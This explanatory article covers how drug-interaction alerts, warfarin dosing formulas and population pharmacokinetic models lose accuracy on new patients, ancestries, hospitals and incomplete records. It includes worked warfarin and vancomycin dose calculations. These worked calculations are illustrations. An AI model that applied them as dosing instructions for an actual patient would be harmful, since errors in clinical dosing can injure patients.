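# How drug-dosing and drug-interaction models fail on new patients, new drugs and incomplete records

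## How drug-dosing and drug-interaction models work and what they assume

Drug-dosing and drug-interaction models are formulas, rule sets and computer programs that help clinicians decide how much of a drug to give a patient and whether it is safe to combine with the patient's other drugs. Hospitals, pharmacies and online prescribing services use them. Dosing is difficult because the same dose produces very different blood concentrations in different people, depending on their kidneys, liver, size, age and genes, and for some drugs the margin between too little and too much is narrow. Checking for interactions is difficult because the number of possible pairs rises quickly with each added drug. A patient on ten drugs has 45 pairs, too many for a prescriber to check from memory.

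Developers build all of these tools from data on patients already treated, experiments already run and interactions already reported. A tool applies to a new patient only to the extent that the patient, the available drugs and the state of the record resemble those behind that data. Five kinds of tool are in use, and they depend on this resemblance in different ways.

### Interaction alerts from a curated database

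The interaction alert is the tool most prescribers know best. Pharmacologists and editors read the literature and write rules for pairs of drugs, giving each rule a severity grade. When a prescriber enters an order in the electronic health record (EHR, a provider's digital record of diagnoses, tests, notes and medicines), the software compares the new drug with every drug on the patient's active medication list. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* describes such a system at practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. It used about 5,000 active rules, which the hospitals' network took from commercial databases and had its own committee review.

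A drug-interaction model's output appears as a warning on the prescriber's screen. *Incidence, burden, and associated factors of severe potential drug–drug interactions* lists the five levels that Lexi-Interact, a widely used commercial database, assigns to drug pairs: X (avoid the combination), D (consider changing the therapy), C (monitor), B (no action needed) and A (no known interaction). The prescriber then either cancels the order or overrides the alert, as *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* describes. In some hospitals, a second person reviews the overrides. At the teaching hospital in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, pharmacists did this and could recommend a change.

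In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification program for electronic health record software. Under ONC's *§170.315(a)(4) Drug-drug, drug-allergy interaction checks for CPOE*, certified software must warn of drug-drug and drug-allergy interactions before the prescriber completes an order. It must also let designated users or administrators adjust the severity level. ONC's clarifications do not require a check when a clinician reviews or updates the medication list, and ONC expects checks only on structured data, meaning coded entries rather than free-text notes. The criterion does not appear on ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, which lists the certification criteria the agency proposed to remove or revise in a round of deregulation.

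An alert of this kind therefore needs a complete, correctly coded medication list and a database that contains the pair. The absence of an alert is only weak evidence that two drugs are safe together. DrugBank, a free academic database with more than 1.3 million interacting pairs, warns that its "No interactions found" result does not establish safety, according to *Unveiling Drug-Drug Interactions in Dental Patients*. Databases also sometimes disagree about how severe an interaction is. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, one database grades the combination of the heart drug amiodarone and the blood thinner dabigatran as severe, while two others grade it as moderate. Finally, a rule about two drugs does not account for the patient unless someone has written patient details into it, which is one source of false alarms.

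### Machine-learned interaction predictors

A curated database holds only the interactions that somebody has observed or inferred and then written up. To fill the gaps, developers train machine-learning models on pairs already listed in a source such as DrugBank. They describe each drug by its chemical structure, the proteins it binds, the enzymes that break it down, or its position in the network of known interactions. Given the descriptions of a new pair, the model outputs a score between 0 and 1 or a predicted type of interaction, such as one drug raising the blood level of the other. The score seldom goes straight to a prescriber, and is used mostly by researchers and database editors to decide which pairs deserve a laboratory test or a closer reading of the literature.

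A drug-interaction predictor assumes that similar drugs interact similarly. Training it also requires examples of drug pairs that do not interact, and developers commonly use pairs that an interaction database does not list. Any unreported interaction among these pairs is therefore labeled as a non-interaction in the training data.

### Regression dosing formulas

A regression formula for dosing is, in its simplest form, a weighted sum:

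dose = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are facts about the patient, such as age, weight or a genetic variant. Researchers choose the weights, b, that best fit data from patients whose eventual dose or drug level they already know. A doctor or pharmacist then enters a new patient's values and gets a starting dose, often before anyone has measured the drug's effect. Formulas for the blood thinner warfarin are the best-known example. Other formulas predict exposure to the drug, and the clinician chooses the dose. *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing*, a review by Gong, Ren and colleagues (2026), includes one such formula for the epilepsy drug levetiracetam. It uses only hemoglobin and creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, and suits hospitals that can't measure drug levels.

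The inputs can themselves be estimates. Clinicians rarely measure creatinine clearance directly; they calculate it, commonly with the Cockcroft-Gault formula:

creatinine clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × serum creatinine)

with weight in kilograms, creatinine in mg/dL, and a factor of 0.85 for women. Creatinine comes from muscle, so a frail patient with little muscle can have a reassuring result and poor kidneys. A dosing formula built on top of this one inherits the error.

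When the researchers leave a factor out of the sum, the weights still include its average effect in the original patients. The formula is therefore right for a new group only if that effect is about the same on average in that group.

### Population pharmacokinetic models

Pharmacokinetics is the study of how a drug moves through the body. Its central quantity for dosing is clearance, the volume of blood or plasma freed of a drug per unit of time. Benet and Sodhi (2025), in *Simplifying Pharmacokinetics, Applying it to Drug and Dosage Form Development*, state the relation behind most dosing decisions: exposure equals bioavailability times dose, divided by clearance. Bioavailability is the fraction of the dose that reaches the circulation intact, and for a drug given into a vein it is 1. Exposure over a day (AUC24) is the area under the drug-concentration curve over 24 hours. For an intravenous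 drug, then,

AUC24 = daily dose / clearance

The daily dose equals the patient's clearance multiplied by the target daily exposure. This holds at steady state, when the body eliminates as much drug each day as it receives, and under first-order kinetics, when it removes a constant proportion of the drug per hour. For a patient with a clearance of 3 liters an hour and a target daily exposure of 480 mg·h/L, the daily dose is 3 × 480 = 1,440 mg.

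The antibiotic vancomycin shows why a dosing calculation needs an accurate clearance figure. For serious infections with resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*, Rybak, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Executive summary with focus on pediatrics*, give a target exposure of 400 to 600, assuming that 1 mg/L of the drug is enough to stop the bacteria growing. Lower exposure risks treatment failure, and higher exposure risks kidney damage. If the patient above clears 2 liters an hour, 1,440 mg a day produces an exposure of 720, which is above the target range. If the true figure is 4 liters an hour, the same dose produces an exposure of 360, which is below it.

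A population pharmacokinetic model supplies the clearance estimate. It is a set of equations for how a drug moves through the body, with typical values and between-patient variation estimated from a group of patients. Le, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Informed Precision Dosing*, break it into a structural model, which traces the concentration curve of a typical patient; covariates such as weight, age and kidney function, which shift that curve; and terms for the variation that remains between patients and within one patient over time. A common form for clearance is

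CL = CL(typical) × (kidney function / reference value)^θ × e^η

where θ fixes how steeply clearance rises with kidney function, and η is the individual's own departure from what the covariates predict. Before any blood test the software sets η to zero and recommends a dose for the average patient with those characteristics. Pharmacologists call this an *a priori* prediction.

Once the laboratory reports a drug level, the software revises the estimate by Bayesian forecasting. It looks for the value of η that makes the following sum smallest (in the simplest case, with one level and one unknown):

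(measured − predicted level)² / σ² + η² / ω²

Here σ² is the variance of the assay error and other noise, and ω² is the variance between patients. The left-hand term pulls the estimate toward the patient's own blood test, and the right-hand term pulls it toward the population values. If the level comes back higher than expected and the clearance estimate drops from 3 to 2.4 liters an hour, the dose for the same target drops to 1,152 mg. *Discrepancies Between Bayesian Vancomycin Models Can Affect Clinical Decisions* explains that one level is enough for this method, whereas the plain equations need two. But with a single level, the estimate still depends heavily on the population values, and if they describe the wrong population, the dose will tend to be too high or too low.

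Someone has to supply the data for a dosing model. In *A prospective feasibility study evaluating the implementation of model-informed precision dosing*, the clinical team entered age, weight, height and serum creatinine into a cloud program that was not connected to the hospital's EHR. *Population pharmacokinetic modeling of tacrolimus using real-world data for precision dosing* describes a web calculator for tacrolimus, a drug against transplant rejection, in children under three. The calculator uses covariates, past doses, drug levels and the date of surgery to recommend a dose, rounded to the nearest 0.05 mg, and predict a concentration curve. *Clinical Use of Bayesian Model-Informed Precision Dosing in Routine Practice* (Alghamdi, 2026) reports that pharmacists commonly interpret the output in routine care, and that they mostly use the software once a drug level is available, not for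 the first dose. The treating clinician makes the final decision.

Gong and colleagues describe hybrid models that feed a population model's clearance and volume estimates, along with other patient data, into a machine-learning algorithm that predicts the drug level. These predictions depend on both the patients used to build the population model and those used to train the algorithm.

### Language models that check or renew prescriptions

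Language models, the programs behind chatbots, take in text and produce text. The input may be a prescription with extracts from the EHR, a patient's typed answers, or a fill record, which lists the prescriptions pharmacies have dispensed but doesn't include test results or notes. The output is a list of possible errors, or advice to approve a renewal, refuse it or send it to a clinician. A pharmacist or doctor usually acts on that advice, though a renewal service may let the software issue the prescription itself.

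A dosing calculator normally won't return a dose if the creatinine field is empty. A language model has no fixed set of fields, and it can produce a fluent recommendation even when the text doesn't include the patient's kidney function, unless its designers build in a check for it.

### How the data can change

One notation covers all five tools. Let X stand for everything recorded about the patient and the drugs, and Y for what the model predicts: a drug level, the right dose, a harmful interaction. The data follow a joint distribution P(X, Y), which splits into two parts:

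P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X) is the mix of patients and inputs. P(Y | X) is the relation between inputs and outcome, which a predictive model learns. A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution P(X, Y) that the model was built on and the one in which it is used.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, a hospital might apply a vancomycin model built on middle-aged adults to a ward of eighty-year-olds, whose clearance depends on kidney function in the same way. A flexible model may still predict accurately if its training data included enough elderly patients, but its predictions may be poor if it has to extrapolate.

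In concept shift, the distribution of outcomes for given inputs, P(Y | X), changes. Suppose doctors at a transplant center start giving voriconazole, an antifungal that sharply reduces tacrolimus clearance. If the center's tacrolimus model has no field for voriconazole, the same recorded inputs will now correspond to higher tacrolimus levels.

In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) judge that mixed shifts, in which several things change at once, are more common than not in healthcare. They also warn that statistics alone may not reveal the cause of a shift. In their hypothetical example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital, where the input data look different. Engineers reweight the training data to resemble the new patients, a standard remedy for covariate shift, but this helps little because the hospital's monitors give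 different readings for the same patient. A new creatinine assay could cause the same problem for a dosing model, making the patients appear to have changed when only the laboratory test had.

Missingness shift is a change in which data are missing from the record. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) defines it by multiplying each entry of X by a mask, which is 1 if the record captures the entry and 0 if it does not. The true P(X, Y) stays fixed while the pattern of masking changes. For example, if a clinic loses its pharmacy data feed, drugs that patients still take disappear from their medication lists.

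When the record marks a value as missing, the marks can be added to X as extra inputs. Zhou and colleagues prove that the problem then reduces to covariate shift, provided that the gaps arise independently of the other inputs or depend only on inputs that are always recorded. But a medication list usually doesn't mark missing entries, so a drug that nobody wrote down looks the same as a drug the patient doesn't take.

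A two-variable example from the same paper, adapted here to drugs, shows how severe this problem can be. Suppose two fields record whether a patient takes a blood thinner, one filled from hospital orders and the other from a pharmacy feed. At the first hospital, the pharmacy field is nearly always complete and the orders field is nearly always empty, so the fitted model puts all its weight on the pharmacy field. At the second hospital, the pattern is reversed. The only field the model uses is now almost always zero, and its predictions are no better than guessing the average for every patient. If the inputs are correlated but not identical, the error can be arbitrarily larger than the error from guessing the average.

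### Why a value is missing

Statisticians use three standard assumptions about why data are missing. Data are missing completely at random if the absence has nothing to do with the patient, as when a server fault erases an afternoon's laboratory results. They are missing at random if the absence depends only on information in the record, as when doctors order fewer creatinine tests for young patients and every patient's age is recorded. They are missing not at random if the absence depends on the missing value itself or on something unrecorded. For example, a patient who misuses a sedative may leave it off their medication list because of the misuse.

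Why a value is missing determines which ways of filling it in are legitimate. Filling in a missing creatinine from patients of the same age is defensible under the missing-at-random assumption, but it can bias the dose if doctors skipped the test because the patient looked well. Telling which case applies requires knowing how the clinic works, because the recorded data alone are not enough.

### How to score a model

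The most demanding of the common tests is external validation, in which researchers try a finished model on patients from a hospital or population that did not supply its training data. The performance measures they calculate depend on the kind of output the model produces.

For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient bleeds, the usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Evaluators of interaction predictors apply it to drug pairs instead of patients. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so a fault that halved every predicted risk would leave it unchanged, even though every number shown to the clinician would be wrong. Evaluators can detect that fault by checking calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed values or risks.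 If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% should have the event.

For doses and drug levels, the mean absolute error is the average size of the miss, regardless of direction, in the original units. The percentage prediction error expresses each miss relative to the measured value:

100 × (predicted − measured) / measured

If the model predicts 12 mg/L and the laboratory measures 15 mg/L, the absolute error is 3 mg/L and the percentage error is −20%. Researchers often report both the median signed error, which shows bias, and the median size of the errors regardless of sign, which shows imprecision. Both are necessary because a model that is 40% too high in half its patients and 40% too low in the rest can show no bias.

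Another measure is the share of predictions within 30% of the measured level. If the measured level is 15 mg/L, any prediction from 10.5 to 19.5 mg/L counts as close enough. A clinician can use this share to see how often the model is close, but an error of 31% counts the same as an error of 300%.

Any of these scores for a pharmacokinetic model should be reported with when the forecast was made. *Population pharmacokinetics of piperacillin based on multicenter data*, a study of an antibiotic in critically ill women, scores the model's forecasts of each patient's second drug level twice, once using patient characteristics alone and once adding the first measured level. Only the score based on patient characteristics alone is relevant to the first dose, because a clinician has to choose that dose before any drug level has been measured.

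## Warfarin dosing formulas in patients of other ancestries and at other hospitals

Warfarin prevents blood clots by slowing the liver's production of clotting factors. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot, and too much can cause severe bleeding. The right dose varies widely from patient to patient. In *Comparison of Nine Statistical Model Based Warfarin Pharmacogenetic Dosing Algorithms*, which covers 4,798 patients from an international database, the stable dose averaged 32 mg a week with a standard deviation of 17 mg.

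Clinicians adjust the warfarin dose using a blood test, the international normalized ratio (INR). A laboratory times how long the patient's plasma takes to clot, divides by the normal time and corrects for the reagent. A normal INR is about 1, and most patients have a target of 2 to 3. The INR responds slowly because clotting factors made before treatment stay in the blood for days. *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* (Fülöp, Tóth and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional practice of starting everyone on 5 mg a day and adjusting from there, which often takes several weeks. Researchers developed dosing formulas to start patients closer to the right dose.

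Two genes account for much of the variation in the dose people need. VKORC1 encodes the enzyme that warfarin blocks, which recycles the vitamin K needed for clotting factors. People with the letter A instead of G at one position near this gene make less of the enzyme and need less warfarin. CYP2C9 encodes the liver enzyme that breaks down the stronger of warfarin's two mirror-image forms. Geneticists label the gene's versions with an asterisk and a number, and \*1 is the normal version. According to the supplement to the Clinical Pharmacogenetics Implementation Consortium (CPIC) warfarin guideline (Johnson, Caudle and colleagues, 2016), \*2 works at about half the maximum speed, and two copies of \*3 leave almost no activity. In *Use of pharmacogenetic and clinical factors to predict the therapeutic dose* (2008), each VKORC1 A lowered the dose by 28%, each \*2 by 19% and each \*3 by 33%.

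### The 2009 consortium formula

The International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium (IWPC) published a widely used formula in *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009). Its members used data from 4,043 patients to build one version with clinical facts only and another that adds the two genes. The genetic version is a sum of these terms:

| Fact about the patient | Amount added |
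|---|---|
| Starting value | 5.6044 |
| Age | −0.2614 per decade |
| Height | +0.0087 per cm |
| Weight | +0.0128 per kg |
| VKORC1 A/G | −0.8677 |
| VKORC1 A/A | −1.6974 |
| VKORC1 unknown | −0.4854 |
| CYP2C9 \*1/\*2 | −0.5211 |
| CYP2C9 \*1/\*3 | −0.9357 |
| CYP2C9 \*2/\*2 | −1.0616 |
| CYP2C9 \*2/\*3 | −1.9206 |
| CYP2C9 \*3/\*3 | −2.3312 |
| CYP2C9 unknown | −0.2188 |
| Asian | −0.1092 |
| Black or African American | −0.2760 |
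| Race missing or mixed | −0.1032 |
| Takes a drug that speeds up warfarin breakdown (such as rifampin) | +1.1816 |
| Takes amiodarone | −0.5503 |

The total is the square root of the weekly dose in milligrams. Take a 60-year-old Black woman who is 165 cm tall, weighs 80 kg, has VKORC1 G/G and CYP2C9 \*1/\*1, and takes none of the listed drugs:

5.6044 − (0.2614 × 6) + (0.0087 × 165) + (0.0128 × 80) − 0.2760 = 6.2195

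6.2195² = 38.7 mg a week, or about 5.5 mg a day

If the laboratory had found one copy of \*3, the total would drop to 5.2838 and the weekly dose to 27.9 mg.

Some of the weights depend heavily on who was in the data. The largest positive weight is for taking a drug that speeds up warfarin's breakdown, but only 51 of the 4,798 patients in the database took one. The weight for an unknown VKORC1 genotype is a compromise between the weights for the genotypes that untested patients might have. A hospital that never tests the gene subtracts 0.4854 for everyone, which is too little for patients with A/A and too much for those with G/G.

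### Variants that the test does not look for

A typical CYP2C9 test checks only selected positions in the gene, and the laboratory reports \*1 by default if it finds none of the variants on its list. A panel limited to \*2 and \*3 suits Europeans best. Fülöp and colleagues give frequencies of 8–19% for \*2 and 6–10% for \*3 in Europeans, compared with 0.5–1.5% for \*3 in Africans. Other reduced-function variants, including \*5, \*6, \*8 and \*11, occur mostly in people of African ancestry. Johnson and colleagues give their highest evidence grade to the finding that carriers of these variants need less warfarin.

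Suppose the woman in the example carries one copy of \*8. The laboratory still reports \*1/\*1, her record doesn't mark the result as incomplete, and the formula still gives 38.7 mg. If we assume for illustration that \*8 has the same weight as \*2, she needs 5.6984² = 32.5 mg, and the formula's dose is 19% too high. In a population where \*8 is common, the relationship between reported genotype and required dose changes, which is concept shift.

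Johnson and colleagues describe a missing variant, in the gene CALU, that raises the dose by 14.5% in African Americans. The variant is found in 11–14% of gene copies in African Americans, compared with 0.2% in white people. They also estimate that the genes VKORC1, CYP2C9 and CYP4F2 together explain about 35% of dose variation in white patients but only about 10% in African Americans.

### Two trials with opposite results

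The largest direct evidence of harm from this gap comes from the Clarification of Optimal Anticoagulation through Genetics (COAG) trial, which Kimmel, French and colleagues (2013) report in *A Pharmacogenetic versus a Clinical Algorithm for Warfarin Dosing*. At 18 US centers, they randomly assigned 1,015 adults starting warfarin to receive their first five days of doses either from formulas that used only clinical facts or from formulas that also included VKORC1, \*2 and \*3. The pills came in capsules so that neither patients nor clinicians knew the dose during the first four weeks. The main outcome was the percentage of time with an INR between 2 and 3, from day 4 or 5 to day 28.

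| Patients analyzed | Genotype-guided | Clinical formula | Adjusted difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 955 | 45.2% | 45.4% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |
| 255 Black patients | 35.2% | 43.5% | −8.3 (−15.0 to −2.0) |
| 700 other patients | 48.8% | 46.1% | +2.8 (−1.0 to 6.6) |

The overall difference was therefore nearly zero because it averaged a loss for about a quarter of the patients with a small, uncertain gain for the rest. Black patients in the genotype-guided group were also more likely to have an INR above 3, as expected if the formula overestimated their doses. The trial was too small to show whether bleeding or clotting rates differed.

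In EU-PACT, a trial whose results appeared the same month, patients with atrial fibrillation or clots in the veins spent more time in the therapeutic range on genotype-guided doses than on standard dosing, according to I.M. Matters (2013), a publication for internal medicine doctors. Patients on genotype-guided doses also had fewer episodes of excessive anticoagulation (Francis, Lane and colleagues, 2014, *A Review of A Priori Regression Models for Warfarin Maintenance Dose Prediction*). Most EU-PACT patients were of European ancestry.

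Ancestry may explain part of the difference between COAG and EU-PACT. Under COAG's clinical formula, Black patients spent 43.5% of the time in range, close to the 46.1% for other patients. Under the genetic formula, the gap widened to 35.2% against 48.8%. Kimmel and colleagues acknowledge that this could be chance, but they had planned the comparison in advance and expected a difference. According to *Machine Learning for Prediction of Stable Warfarin Dose in US Latinos*, a later analysis showed that leaving out the African CYP2C9 variants led to significant overdosing in Black patients. Ancestry doesn't explain the whole difference between the trials, though, because the genetic formula's benefit in COAG's other patients was small and may have been zero.

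The trials also used different comparison groups. Kimmel (2015), in *Warfarin pharmacogenomics*, points out that COAG measured what genetic data add to a clinical formula, whereas EU-PACT compared a formula using both genetic and clinical data with a relatively fixed starting dose. Some of the benefit in EU-PACT may therefore have come from adjusting the dose for age, weight and other drugs, which a clinic can do without a genetic test.

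The dosing protocol is a third possible cause. COAG patients started on their predicted maintenance dose. EU-PACT patients started higher and stepped down over three days, by an amount that depended on CYP2C9. If M is the daily maintenance dose and κ the hourly rate at which the body eliminates the drug, the loading formula in Johnson and colleagues' supplement simplifies to

L = M / (1 − e^(−72κ))

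The patient takes M + 1.5(L − M) on day 1, L on day 2 and M + 0.5(L − M) on day 3. The first dose is 1.52 times M for a patient with \*1/\*1 (κ = 0.0189) and 1.95 times M for a patient with \*1/\*3 (κ = 0.0132). Slow metabolizers need a smaller maintenance dose but take longer to reach a steady level on it. In COAG, they may have spent longer below the target range even when the formula predicted their maintenance dose correctly.

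According to *Cardiovascular precision medicine*, patients with genotype-guided doses had better clinical outcomes in a third large trial, GIFT, but its formula also included CYP4F2 and its main outcome was different, so it doesn't settle the matter. None of the three trials varied ancestry, comparator and protocol one at a time, so the difference between COAG's non-Black patients and EU-PACT could come from the comparator, the protocol or both. Neither can explain the worse result for Black patients within COAG, because everyone there had the same comparator and protocol. Untested variants are the most likely cause.

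CPIC now advises against genetic dosing for African Americans who have results only for \*2 and \*3, according to *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics*. If the laboratory finds one of the African variants, CPIC recommends reducing the calculated dose further. The evidence comes mainly from African Americans, whose ancestry is mostly West African, and the advice may not hold for patients from other parts of Africa.

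### Does a race term help?

Both COAG formulas had a race term, and the IWPC formula has three. A race term adjusts for the average effect of all the differences between groups that the formula leaves out.

The sizes of the terms for Asian and Black patients suggest what those terms stand in for. Fülöp and colleagues report typical doses, adjusted for clinical factors, of 5.7 mg a day for African Americans, 5.1 mg for Europeans and 3.4 mg for Asians. They found the dose-lowering VKORC1 variant in 90% of Asians, 37% of Europeans and 14% of Africans. Once the formula includes VKORC1, the weight for Asian patients would change the example dose by only about 3%, so the gene accounts for nearly all of the original difference of about a third between Asian and European doses. The weight for Black patients is negative, even though their average dose is higher than that of Europeans. VKORC1 explains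 why they need more warfarin on average, and the negative weight suggests that something the formula doesn't measure lowers their dose. The untested CYP2C9 variants are a plausible cause, although the weight alone can't prove it.

The case for a race term is strongest when nobody has tested the patient's genes. Without a race term, a clinical formula would give Asian and European patients of the same age and size the same dose, and many of the Asian patients would receive too much. In the COAG trial, the clinical formula included race and performed almost as well in Black patients as in others.

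The argument against the race term is that an average can be wrong for everyone in the group. Suppose the Black race term in the IWPC formula only represents \*8, and \*8 again has the same weight as \*2. The woman in the example would then need 42.2 mg a week if she didn't carry \*8 and 35.7 mg if she did. The formula gives 38.7 mg in both cases, which is 8% too little for a non-carrier and 8% too much for a carrier.

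The average ancestry of people in a racial category can also differ between countries. *Machine Learning for Prediction of Stable Warfarin Dose in US Latinos* found that the IWPC's clinical formula performed worse for patients who described themselves as Black. It suggests that these patients had less African ancestry on average than the African Americans in COAG, but cautions that the groups were small. The categories are very broad. *Warfarin dosing algorithms*, a review of 433 formulas, had to group sub-Saharan Africans with African Americans, and Indians with Han Chinese. Only 28% of the datasets behind the formulas had at least 5% Black participants, and the median share of Black participants in those datasets was 14%.

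Including race in a dosing formula is a reasonable stopgap when genetic results are missing, but a poor substitute for testing the right variants. It can also give false reassurance. Kimmel and colleagues describe the COAG formulas as validated and adjusted for race, yet the genetic version still did worse for Black patients. The use of race in kidney-function equations has also been disputed.

### The same formula at another hospital

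A formula can lose accuracy even when ancestry is similar. Francis and colleagues tested six regression formulas on 508 patients from a Liverpool study and 133 from the comparison group of EU-PACT, nearly all white. They had sought formulas that explained more than half of the dose variation in the original patients, though this figure was unavailable for one of the six. All six did worse in the new patients, and none explained more than about 40% of the variation in the Liverpool group.

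The formulas' accuracy also varied between the two groups. A formula by Solomon and colleagues explained 34% of the variation in dose in Liverpool and 69% in EU-PACT. A formula by Anderson and colleagues was among the best in Liverpool, at 37%, but the worst in EU-PACT, at 29%. Even a formula developed nearby, in Newcastle, explained only 24% in Liverpool. Francis and colleagues suggest differences in clinical practice as one cause, since the average dose was 4.2 mg a day in Liverpool and 4.8 mg in EU-PACT. Recalibrating a formula could correct for a difference in the average dose, but not for a change in which patients need higher doses.

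The two formulas that don't use genetic data, by Solomon and Le Gal, performed best in the EU-PACT patients. Both use INR results from the first days of treatment. An early INR reflects every variant the patient carries, including untested ones, but it isn't available for the first dose. Using early INRs also led Le Gal's formula to predict negative doses for some patients who had a high INR or had taken little warfarin in the first week.

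Errors were largest for patients who needed unusually low or high doses. On the line that Francis and colleagues fitted to Solomon's predictions in Liverpool, a patient who needs 2 mg a day would get about 3 mg, and one who needs 8 mg would get about 5.9 mg. Any imperfect formula pulls its predictions toward the average, so patients with unusual needs depend most on early INR tests.

*Height, VKORC1 1173, and CYP2C9 Genotypes Determine Warfarin Dose for Pediatric Patients* applied the adult IWPC formula to children in southwest China. The formula's predictions correlated well with the actual doses (0.742) but were too high in 44 children. For an Asian five-year-old who is 110 cm tall, weighs 17 kg and has VKORC1 A/A and CYP2C9 \*1/\*1, the formula gives about 3.3 mg a day, but the children in the study with CYP2C9 \*1/\*1 needed 1.8 mg on average.

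### Machine learning and the question of external validation

Machine-learning models can capture relations that a weighted sum misses, but they still need testing on new populations. Fülöp and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of such models for warfarin, published from 2022 to 2025, with 122,411 patients in total. Six of the studies came from China and none from Africa or South America. No study checked calibration, and only three reported safety outcomes.

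Seven of the 14 studies claimed external validation. According to the review, most of these used patients from a different period at the same institution, which tests whether a model stays accurate over time, but not whether it works at another hospital. The review also concludes that none of the seven tested a model across ethnic groups. That may be too strong, because its table lists one study, by Choi and colleagues, under both South Korea and the United States. In that study, the model's average error rose from 1.0 mg a day in internal testing to 1.8 mg in external testing. The doctors' average error also rose, from 1.3 to 1.8 mg, so the new patients were probably harder to dose, but the model was no longer more accurate than the doctors.

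The highest score in the review came from a much narrower test. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Prediction Model of Stable Warfarin Doses in Patients*, randomly split heart-valve patients from one Beijing hospital into 80% for training and 20% for validation. Fülöp and colleagues report that the model explained 98% of the variation, but suspect overfitting, meaning that it learned accidental details of its training data. They contrast this with 56% for another model in patients from 52 countries and attribute the gap partly to ancestry. But the two studies used different models, patients and data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of ancestry.

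*Machine learning guided prediction of warfarin blood levels for personalized medicine* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts the INR, not the warfarin dose. Xue and colleagues divided 3,261 INR results from 246 heart-surgery patients into a training set and a validation set. The model's correlation was 0.978 on the training set and 0.595 on the validation set. The review presents this fall, its most striking example of lost accuracy, as degradation under external validation, but both sets came from the same dataset.

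The fall therefore reflects overfitting, not the effect of a new hospital or population, as results from other methods in the same paper show. Linear regression's score fell only from 0.588 to 0.527, while that of a method that predicts from the most similar past cases fell from a perfect 1 to 0.305. The random forest that scored 0.978 still had the best validation score of the six methods tried on the raw data.

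Even 0.595 may overstate how well the model predicts INR in new patients. The training set contained 2,446 records, three quarters of the total to the nearest record, which suggests that the researchers split the data by INR result rather than by patient. If so, many patients had results in both the training and validation sets, and the model was partly tested on people whose other results had been used to train it.

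## Pharmacokinetic dosing models in patients unlike those they were built on

A warfarin formula calculates a dose directly from a patient's characteristics, while a population pharmacokinetic model first estimates the patient's clearance. That estimate can be just as wrong for a new population. But laboratories can measure the blood levels of many drugs dosed this way, and one or two results can correct much of the error.

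### A one-compartment model, step by step

The simplest pharmacokinetic model treats the body as a single well-mixed tank. Clearance (CL) sets how fast the tank empties. The volume of distribution (V) is the volume of fluid that would account for the measured concentration if the drug were spread evenly through it. A rapid intravenous dose D raises the concentration by D/V, which then falls along the curve

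C(t) = (D / V) × e^(−kt), where k = CL / V

The half-life is 0.693 × V / CL.

Vancomycin models show where the numbers come from. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review of Vancomycin Population Pharmacokinetic Models in Critically Ill Patients*, list the formulas of one that Medellín and colleagues built on 54 intensive-care patients in Spain:

CL = 2.86 × (creatinine clearance / 100)^0.75 liters an hour

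V = 1.03 × body weight in kilograms, in liters

Clearance is 20% lower in patients on a ventilator. A 70 kg patient who is not on a ventilator and has a creatinine clearance of 100 mL/min has a predicted drug clearance of 2.86 L/h, a volume of distribution of 72 liters and a half-life of about 17 hours.

The model adds random variation around these typical values, 28% for clearance and 49% for volume. About two thirds of patients with exactly these characteristics would have a clearance between 2.2 and 3.8 L/h. A last term, 4.3 mg/L, covers assay error and everything else that makes a measured level differ from the curve.

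All of these numbers come from the source patients, including the choice of which characteristics to include. Kovacevic and colleagues, who studied 73 intensive-care patients in Bosnia and Herzegovina, arrived at different formulas:

CL = 1.93 + 0.024 × creatinine clearance

V = 0.511 × body weight

For the same 70 kg patient, the Bosnian model predicts a clearance of 4.33 L/h and a volume of 36 liters. To reach a daily exposure of 480 mg·h/L, a doctor would give 2,078 mg a day with the Bosnian model and 1,373 mg with the Spanish one.

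### How a measured level corrects the estimate

For the vancomycin patient discussed earlier, a predicted clearance of 3 L/h and a target exposure of 480 mg·h/L led to a dose of 1,440 mg a day. If the true clearance is 4.5 L/h, that dose gives an exposure of only 320 mg·h/L, below the usual range of 400 to 600. The patient would need 2,160 mg a day to reach the target.

Clearance this high is common in intensive care, where it is called augmented renal clearance. Xu and colleagues explain that severe inflammation and large volumes of intravenous fluid can increase blood flow through the kidneys, which then remove more drug. If clearance varies by 30% between patients, about 9% of the source population would have a clearance at least 1.5 times the prediction, compared with half of the patients in a population whose typical clearance is 4.5 L/h.

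A blood level reveals the error. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the patient receives the 1,440 mg as a continuous infusion of 60 mg an hour. At steady state, the concentration is the hourly dose divided by clearance, so the model predicts 20 mg/L, but the laboratory reports 13.3 mg/L. With 30% variation between patients and measurement noise of 2 mg/L, Bayesian forecasting gives these results:

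| Levels used | Estimated clearance (L/h) | New daily dose (mg) | Resulting exposure (mg·h/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 1,440 | 320 |
| One, at 13.3 mg/L | 4.18 | 2,006 | 446 |
| Two, both at 13.3 mg/L | 4.31 | 2,070 | 460 |

One measured level is enough to bring this patient's exposure into range. The estimate stays below 4.5 L/h because it still gives some weight to the lower population values, and that weight also comes from the source patients. With the Spanish model's noise of 4.3 mg/L, one level would raise the estimate only to 3.73 L/h, and the exposure would be 398, just short of the range.

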